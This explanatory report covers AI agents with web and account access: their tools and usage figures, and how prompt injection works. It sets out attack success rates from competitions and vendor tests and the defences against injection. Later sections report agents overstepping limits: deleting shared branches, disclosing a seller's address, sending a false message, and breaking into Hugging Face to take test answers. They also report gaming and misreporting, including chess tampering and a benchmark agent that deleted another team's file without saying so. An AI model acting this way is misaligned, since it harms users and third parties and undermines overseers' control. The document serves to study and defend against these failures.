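# AI agents with web access: risks, responsibility, and the limits schools and employers can set

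## What are these agents, and what can they reach?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool and reading the result. A tool is a function the model can call, such as web search, page retrieval, browser control, email or payment. The model is a large language model, the same kind that answers questions in a chatbot like ChatGPT. A chatbot with no tools can only draft a letter of complaint, while an agent with an email tool can also send it.

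What an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of actions open to an agent its "action space" and gives ChatGPT as an example. However capable the model is, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive tool, gives login details to a browser tool, or gives an access token to a tool that runs code.

### One errand, step by step

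Suppose a user asks an agent to find someone to repair their dishwasher this week and book the visit. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program has to open web pages for it. When that text is a tool call, such as a request to search, open an address or click a button, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then uses all of this text to choose the next step. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model reports that the task is finished, reaches the provider's limit, or stops with a question for the user.

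| Step | What the agent reads | What it sends | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the goal | The user's message and any stored memory, such as a home address | All of that, to the company running the model | Nothing yet |
| Searches the web | A list of local repair firms | The query, with the town and perhaps the dishwasher's brand, to a search engine | Nothing |
| Opens three firms' pages | Prices, hours, reviews and whatever other text is on the page | A page request to each firm | Almost nothing: a line in each firm's visitor log |
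| Checks the calendar | The user's week, including appointments that have nothing to do with dishwashers | A request that carries the user's permission | Nothing with read-only access; otherwise any entry |
| Submits a booking form | The form's fields and conditions | Name, address, phone number, perhaps a card payment | A technician's Thursday slot and the user's bank balance |
| Reports back | The confirmation page | A summary to the user | The calendar, and the memory it will use next time |

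Nearly all of this errand is information-gathering, and one click near the end makes the booking. Any earlier mistake carries over into that booking. If the agent took the free afternoon to be Thursday when it was Tuesday, the confirmation page will still look correct. An approval prompt before the final click doesn't cover the whole errand either, because by then a search engine, three repair firms and the company running the model have all received information. Reading the pages is also risky, because any of them may contain text that the agent mistakes for instructions (prompt injection).

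### Four levels of access

The most limited agents can only search the public web, retrieve pages and write an answer from them. They change nothing outside the conversation, so the harm comes from someone acting on the answer or from the queries, which can reveal an illness or a job hunt to whoever receives them. An agent can also gather public information about a named person far faster than someone searching by hand.

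An agent with a browser but no accounts can click, type and do whatever a website allows an anonymous visitor to do, such as request quotes, reserve a table or post a comment. This can harm people who never chose to use an agent, such as a repair firm that sends a technician to a booking nobody meant to make. Stein counts browser control as a general-purpose tool because it gives the agent access to the whole web, whereas a tool for one ticket seller's listings gives access only to those listings.

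An agent can do much more when it works inside a logged-in session, where a website already recognises the user. Agentic browsers (web browsers with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user) can work this way. The agent then acts through the user's account and can do as much damage as the account allows. It can buy things from a shop that has saved the user's card, or hand in a quiz in a learning management system, the website through which a school delivers courses, quizzes and assignments. Access to webmail may be the most consequential, since so many other services send their password resets there. The website may have little evidence that an agent is acting rather than the user. In *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, Manic (2026) points out that Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, browses the web as the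 user's own activity.

Muse belongs to the widest level, an always-on assistant with email, files, memory and payments. According to SiliconANGLE, it needs connections to a person's email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app, makes suggestions unprompted, and acts on details the user mentioned only once. OpenAI's rival product, dots, works similarly. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an assistant that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the assistant has to have details of the purchase, monitor the price without being asked, and deal with the shop in the user's name.

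An always-on assistant adds risk because it runs continuously and accumulates information. A mistake can continue for hours before anyone checks, and a wrong fact saved in memory can spoil unrelated tasks. An agent with access to both an inbox and a bank account can also infer things it couldn't learn from either alone.

These levels rank what an agent could reach, but providers can narrow that reach. Muse users can let the agent read their mail without letting it send any. Meta also describes a second agent, Sentinel, which runs on the same cloud computer and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta keeps passwords in storage that lets Muse use them without seeing them, which makes them harder to steal but doesn't limit what the agent does once it has signed in. The ranking is therefore rough, since an always-on assistant with read-only mail could well be safer than an agentic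 browser left open on a bank's website.

Agents also differ in how much they do before asking a person. Stein treats this as autonomy, which depends on how someone configures the system, not on its tools. He cites a survey of people who build and run agents, in which 68% typically let them take ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in. Consumer assistants are moving toward more autonomy. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls dots "always-on agents" that take on ongoing responsibility, with the user defining what they may do on their own.

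### Who is involved

Five terms cover most of the people and companies involved with an agent. The developer trains the AI model. The provider offers the finished agent product. The deployer is an organisation, such as an employer or a school, that uses an agent in its work. The user gives the agent its task. A third party is anyone affected who did not choose to use the agent, such as the repair firm, the other customer who wanted the Thursday appointment, or, in Meta's example, the friends whose dietary restrictions Muse can remember before it sends dinner invitations.

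One company often fills several of these roles. Meta trains the Muse Spark model and sells the Muse agent built on it, so it is both developer and provider. If its staff use Muse at work, it is also the deployer. The same is true of OpenAI and dots. A start-up that rents a model from OpenAI and sells a travel agent built on it is only a provider. A plumber who uses Muse to manage the business's bookings is both deployer and user.

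An organisation can also become a deployer without deciding to. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots were off during a preview period for eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces unless an administrator enabled them. From November 18, 2026, they became available by default unless the administrator opted out. A university with an eligible workspace that did nothing has therefore made an always-on agent available to its members.

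Some participants fit none of the five names well. Stripe handles payment for Muse through its Link service, which generates a one-time card so that the shop never sees the real one. Tools also come from many kinds of publishers. Stein lists AI companies, software firms such as Asana, a bank, and open-source programmers. If a booking tool wrongly reports that a slot is free, the tool's author has contributed to the mistake.

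It is also not always clear whose interests a provider is paid to serve. During Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that most people should get Muse free and that Meta would collect a fee on the transactions it helps bring about, which he expects businesses to pay. A shop could then be both a third party to the user's errand and a paying customer of the provider.

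### How widely people use them

The largest body of evidence on what agents can do is Stein's study of 177,436 agent tools, which covers November 2024 to February 2026. The tools connect to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish them in small programs called MCP servers, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and each server offers one or more tools. Stein collected 73,338 candidates from GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used a language model to remove any that weren't real servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388. The same model sorted the tools into three kinds: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. To check the sorting, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning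 each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools made up 36% of the tools on offer, but their share of use, which Stein estimates from downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Such open-ended tools were about 14% of those published but 45% of downloads. People who install tools for agents increasingly want agents that can act in settings nobody has restricted in advance.

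Software and IT account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while tools matching teaching occupations account for 0.3% of downloads. The education tools include a server for Canvas, a widely used learning management system, that can grade students in bulk and upload course materials. Most of its use is in North America. Stein classifies it as low-stakes action. The stakes score comes from a US survey that asks workers how much their own decisions affect other people and their employer, so it measures the occupation rather than the particular act, and a grade might matter more to the student than the score suggests.

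Stein singles out financial transactions as the area where potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast. A trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities included tracking these transactions. Agents are also helping to build their own tools. The share of new servers whose code shows signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

The download figures count installations, not tool calls, so a tool that someone installs and uses a thousand times counts the same as one that someone installs and forgets. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data. The figures also leave out ready-made connectors inside consumer products, the kind a user adds to a chatbot with one click. Stein suggests that the numbers may mostly show what developers are trying out. This fits data from Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, where only about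 30% of queries between July and October 2025 fell under computing and mathematical occupations. The trend towards action is probably real, since it is large and shows up within one consistent measure, but 65% is not the share of all agent activity that changes something.

The study also ends before the autumn of 2026, when two of the largest AI companies began offering always-on assistants to the public. Meta announced Muse on September 8 and began rolling it out in the United States, free for most uses (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI followed with its "dots" on September 29. Fried (2026) wrote in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that Meta went straight for its enormous consumer audience, while OpenAI began with Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, giving each one dot with its own cloud computer.

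That contrast has since narrowed. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approvals had delayed them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the United States can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet. OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address.

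The best usage numbers are for Muse, and they come from Meta. Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, roughly one in forty, had set it up in a month and a half. About 25% of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and their average purchase was over $200. Zuckerberg gave these figures to investors without explaining what counts as using Muse on a given day, which matters because Muse acts unprompted. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published by The Information, reported internal data from some weeks after the launch. More than 4 million people used Muse in some way, and more than 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction a week. No comparable count seems to be public for dots.

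Chatbots remain far more common than agents. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center figure of 49% for adults who use chatbots. These figures seem inconsistent, since weekly users should be the smaller group, but the wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. Neither figure measures how many people use agents. Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate agents from language models in general. Until they do, the share of the population that has given an agent a real task will remain unknown.

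## Can a web page take control of an agent?

A web page can sometimes take control of an agent. Anyone who controls the text on a page, in an email or in a shared file may be able to make an agent that reads it follow their instructions instead of the user's. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the user's computer or passwords. The best-protected agents now resist nearly every attack in their developers' own browser tests. But nobody has found a way to prevent prompt injection completely, and a model that resists almost every attack in one test can be highly vulnerable in another.

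### Why the attack works

An agent adds every tool result to the text that its model reads. After the agent opens three repair firms' pages, that text contains the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the three firms wrote. Providers put markers between these parts and train their models to give the user's words priority over a web page's. But the markers are part of the same text, and the model's preference for the user's words is a tendency learned from examples. In an ordinary agent, nothing outside the model checks who wrote a sentence before the model acts on it.

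Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, argued in June that language models' weakness comes from how they read text. Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026) adds that a year of security flaws and breaches shows why no patch has closed it.

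A rule to ignore every instruction on a web page wouldn't work either, because users want the agent to follow many of them. A repair firm's page may have instructions to enter a postcode before choosing a slot, or to use a different form for urgent jobs. The agent should follow both, but should refuse a request on the page for the user's other appointments. It can tell these requests apart only by judging what the user would want.

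Harmful instructions can even come from the model itself. When a task grows too long for the model to read at once, the agent system summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. Willison (2026) highlights an OpenAI report on models in training that wrote prompt injections to themselves in these summaries.

### What an attacker can gain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim.

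To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read private data, read text from an untrustworthy source, and send data out. Security writers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent has little to leak if it reads only public pages, and it won't encounter an attacker's text if it reads only the user's own notes. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because even requesting a web page sends some text to someone else's server. An always-on assistant such as Muse or a dot has all three abilities whenever the user connects an inbox and lets it browse.

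An attacker can still do damage without a way to send data out. The agent might delete a file, buy the wrong thing or hide a message from the user.

Browser agents are especially exposed. Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an injection, and that a browser agent can do many things an attacker would want, such as filling in forms and downloading files. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safety rules, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). Office assistants have had the same problem. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, allowed an injection to extract data without any action by the user.

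### A public competition

Researchers usually measure how often such attacks work by the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attacker gets the agent to do what they want. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate in a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with AI companies and government AI institutes in the UK and the US.

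The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. In each one, the agent had an ordinary task, and the participant wrote part of something it would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. To win, a participant usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to summarize urgent emails. The attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

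Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. The success rate per attempt stayed steady, so participants were not running out of ideas when the competition closed.

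These rates don't show how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess most of that. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, which doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could test an attack privately before submitting it for a verdict, and they made only 67,634 submissions. The success rate among those submissions is 12.8%.

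### Browser results in 2026

The models in that competition are now old. Anthropic publishes the most detailed recent browser figures, and its September card covers four of its newer models. The test used 110 web environments that the models had not seen in training, with ten attempts in each. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, wrote the injections. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, "auto mode", scans what the agent reads and blocks actions that look dangerous.

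| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

The columns without safeguards show results for the model alone. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always scans what the agent reads, even with auto mode off. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios.

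Earlier results were much worse for some models. Saban (2026) reports in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* that, in a browser test by Anthropic, attackers succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder reported that the rate for Opus 5, released in July, was zero across 129 scenarios with safeguards. Anthropic listed resistance to injection among the largest safety gains of Opus 5 over Opus 4.8.

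Anthropic's newest models are not always its most resistant to attack. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic card from April, attackers succeeded in only one of 148 browser scenarios against the earlier Mythos Preview without safeguards. In September, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than the more powerful Fable 5.1 when both ran without safeguards.

Figures from other companies are harder to compare. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting injections in outside content and 99.99% for resisting direct ones. The first score implies a 2.87% failure rate, close to Fable 5.1's browser result, but the two companies used different tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the Carbon version of Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says no other known benchmark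 has recorded a successful attack on that version. The *FrontierBreach* tests use long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

The closest thing to a shared test is a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its competitions. It covers coding, tools and desktop use. In the September card, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. They succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran it, without Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards.

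These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.

### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate can count either attempts or scenarios, and the difference is often large. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 failed in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%), but those failures were spread across 10 of the 110 scenarios (9%). The first figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the second is the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once.

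The number of tries matters because an attacker can often send another email or edit the page again. If each try succeeded with the same probability p, and no try affected another, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here (1 − p) is the chance that one try fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail.

This formula can overestimate how often repeated attempts succeed. VentureBeat reported that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts an 86% chance of success by the tenth try and near certainty by the 200th, but the actual rate after 200 tries was 78.6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which Opus 4.5 followed a similar pattern.

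| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attack works 89% of the time in two scenarios out of ten and never in the other eight, its average success rate is 17.8%, the same as for Opus 4.6. But even after 200 tries, the attacker has broken only two of the ten. A particular user therefore can't learn much from an average rate, because an attacker may break their set-up almost at once or never.

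The number of scenarios is often small as well. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 matches 11 out of 14, and the 57.1% that VentureBeat gives for the same test with safeguards matches 8 out of 14. Anthropic's desktop test in September had 14 scenarios, so the February test probably did too. If so, the apparent benefit of the safeguards after 200 tries is a difference of three scenarios.

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. Saban attacked two models 140 times in a browser and never succeeded. If the true rate were 2.6%, the chance of 140 failures in a row would be 0.974^140, or about 2.5%. Statisticians conventionally treat anything less likely than that as implausible, so 2.6% is the highest rate that still fits the data. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 2.8% for Opus 5's 129 scenarios and 3.3% for Fable 5.1's 110.

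Ten tries in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence. Counting all 1,100 attempts separately would make the limit for Fable 5.1 look far lower than it should. The 3.3% limit accounts only for chance in sampling. It assumes that the test scenarios resemble what the user's agent will meet, which no calculation can establish.

Tests also change while keeping the same name. In July, The Decoder gave the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 tries. In September it was 4.8%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and testers now ran the models with some of the blocking filters that customers get. Because the test changed, the higher rate doesn't show that Opus 5 became easier to attack.

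### Is the browser problem nearly solved?

Some people at Anthropic are optimistic. Willison quotes Boris Cherny, who works on the company's coding agent, calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved injection in browsers. Substantial evidence supports this view. In September, auto mode stopped every attack on three of the four models. The attackers were professionals, and the test ensured that the agent always encountered their text. A real attacker must first get the agent to open a page, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed.

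Saban's results offer some independent support. He built eight websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and based his attacks on descriptions in earlier papers, which had reported success rates from 42% to 98%, mostly on older models. None of his attacks worked in 140 multi-step trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That count excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment; with it included, two attacks succeeded in 158 trials. In a separate check, Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions encouraged it to follow notices on the page. Saban infers that the resistance comes from training rather than a carefully worded prompt.

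The same paper also has the best evidence against the optimistic view. Saban tested the same two models as coding agents, using skill files, which are instructions for a type of task. Attacks hidden in those files succeeded in up to 40 of 40 trials against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have trained their models hard against injection in browsers, where attacks get the most attention, and that the resistance doesn't extend to other settings. The comparison isn't quite fair, since agents are supposed to follow skill files but not random web pages. Still, someone who saw only the browser results would badly overestimate how safe these models are elsewhere.

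The same model can also do well against one attacker and badly against a stronger one. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, learns from its successes and failures. In 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5 without injection safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and that version succeeded 90.93% of the time. With input scanning on, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and the new version succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

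Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Shade was tested on the same scenarios it had trained on. Few criminals could practise an attack thousands of times on a copy of their victim's set-up, but some could practise on a popular product that works the same way for everyone.

The September browser test was easier for the models in this respect because the red-teamers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reran them on its newer models. The zeros therefore show that auto mode stops attacks written for an older model, but not what would happen if the same people spent a month attacking Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. The cheap automated attacker in Saban's browser test failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries per task and attack. He warns against reading this as proof that better-funded attackers would fail.

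A test commissioned by Anthropic found a 0.00% success rate for attacks on its coding product. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), an outside study, contradicted that result, reporting success rates of 60–80% in a small sample.

The optimists are probably right about ordinary attacks on the best-protected browsers, where an injection copied from elsewhere on the web now has little chance of working. Their argument is much weaker for a determined attacker who studies one product, and for agents that also read code, documents and email. LayerX's demonstration in June shows that it doesn't apply to every browser either. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

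### How developers defend agents

Developers use several kinds of defence, and each has a different weakness.

The first defense is training, in which developers show a model many injections and reward it for continuing with the user's task. It works in every product built on the model and requires nothing from the user, but it works best against attacks like those used in training. Saban thinks that his attacks failed largely because their wording resembled what models have learned to reject, and that automated attackers do better because they find wording that no person would write.

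Another approach is to scan what the agent reads. Anthropic uses probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Microsoft also scans inputs, and it uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart from the rest, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In the September coding test, Anthropic's probes cut the original Shade attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, but they made no difference on the desktop, where two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with or without them.

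A provider can also check what the agent is about to do. Auto mode includes a classifier, a smaller program that sorts each proposed action as safe or dangerous and blocks the dangerous ones. Meta's Sentinel does a similar job for Muse. This check can stop an attack the scanner missed, because sending a month of emails to a stranger looks suspicious whatever text prompted it. It works less well when the harmful action resembles the task. The competition used actions of this kind, such as marking an email as read, because they are normal for an email assistant.

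Two layers of defense usually stop more attacks than one, but how many more depends on whether both miss the same attacks. If a scanner misses 10% of attacks, and an action check independently misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. If the same trick gets past both, the figure could be close to 10%.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes requests related to hacking to the older Opus 4.8, and another that passes requests related to biology to Opus 5. The filters are meant to prevent misuse by the user, but the older model is easier to inject. In the September browser test, these fallback models handled about 16% of attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time when a fallback model answered, and less than 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 did. The stronger version of Shade never succeeded in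 the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

Asking the user to approve important actions may catch some attacks, but only if the user can tell that something is wrong. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users usually see only the agent's final answer, and that the full record of its actions is too long and complex for most people to check.

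The last defence is to give an agent only the access its task needs, so that a successful injection does less harm. Security specialists call this least privilege. An agent that can read a calendar but not email can't forward anyone's messages, even if an injection succeeds.

Some researchers build this kind of limit into the agent's design. In CaMeL, which Saban lists among the defences against injection, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before it sees any outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the web pages and extracts details such as a price or a date. Text on a page can therefore change the details but can't add a step to the plan. Microsoft's FIDES labels each piece of data by how private and how trustworthy it is, and blocks actions that would break a fixed rule about combining data with these labels. Both systems enforce their rules with ordinary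 software, so an attacker can't override them with persuasive text.

An agent with a fixed plan is less flexible. If the repair firm's site unexpectedly requires a phone call, the agent may have to stop and ask, while an ordinary agent would look for another way. An attacker can also still supply a false price or date. Users can get part of the same protection by running the agent in a separate browser profile, signed in only to the sites the task needs.

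## What goes wrong when nobody attacks the agent?

An agent can do harm even when nothing it reads is meant to mislead it. It may misunderstand what the user wanted, or disclose or change something without asking. It may also understand the goal but pursue it in a way the user would have refused. One incident can involve all of these failures, but a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

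### Misread instructions and lost data

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of misbehaviour by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one case, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server. A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, so deleting one can destroy a colleague's unfinished changes.

In an example from Anthropic, adapted from the log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that fit a pattern, and sends a delete command. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else. Both requests were vague, and the agent should have asked what the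 user meant instead of guessing.

Other companies' agents have done more damage. In early 2026, Stein reported that agents in real use had mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. He blames the tools as well as the models, because the tools allowed irreversible actions.

### The keyboard sale

The best-known case of an agent disclosing something without asking involves Muse, Meta's always-on assistant. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes what happened to Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. In late September 2026, Robb listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Muse deal with the buyers.

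Within a day, Muse had agreed to a buyer's offer, arranged a pickup and given out Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there. Muse never told Robb that anyone had come, so the buyer, who had driven half an hour, left angry and empty-handed. Muse had also accepted a bad price, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*.

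Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. If it had permission, tighter enforcement of Robb's settings wouldn't have helped. A seller has to give a buyer an address at some point, but a human helper would first have checked that Robb liked the price and would be home.

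The last message was a different kind of failure because it was false. Sentinel, the agent that is supposed to check what Muse sends, either approved the messages to the buyer or never checked them. Whether anyone owes the buyer for the wasted trip is a separate legal question.

Other agents have also acted without asking. Freedom of the Press Foundation mentions that Muse reportedly read a technology columnist's private messages without explicit permission. Anthropic logged one case in which its agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster, and another in which the agent tried to restructure a live database.

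### Reaching the goal by the wrong means

Some agents understand the request but try to get around obstacles instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "overeager" behaviour, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. The company distinguishes it from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy.

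Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions by the company's own agents that an automated check stopped. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. A third tried to shut down processes across a large computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.

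The most serious known cases came from security tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and taken the answers to the test they were taking (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. In the worst, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

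Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) argues that the company's models "did what their evaluation asked". The exercise called for an attack on a fictional target, and the instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic therefore sees the incidents mainly as a failure of its test set-up. Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) takes a similar view of an earlier experiment, in which researchers told OpenAI's o3 model to beat a chess program that it couldn't beat fairly. The model tampered with the game in 88% of runs. "Nothing malfunctioned," Ward writes, because the model pursued the objective it was given.

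OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face puts more emphasis on the models' conduct, describing them as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the activity in these incidents "unsanctioned" because the models were instructed only to complete an evaluation.

Whether such behaviour counts as misaligned depends partly on the definition. Anthropic typically uses the word for an agent that pursues its own goal, and it found no sign of that in its three incidents. On a broader definition, an agent is misaligned if it knowingly does something the people in charge would not have allowed. The Hugging Face case fits that definition well, since the models took answers they were supposed to work out themselves.

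Anthropic's explanation also doesn't fully account for its own incidents. In all four runs of one test, its oldest model recognised that the system it had entered was real and carried on. Anthropic says the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. A newer model given the same false information about internet access stopped when it realised its target was real. Three incidents are too few for a fair comparison between models, but they suggest that the model matters as well as the instructions.

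### How often do agents cheat or overreach?

The broadest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

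| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
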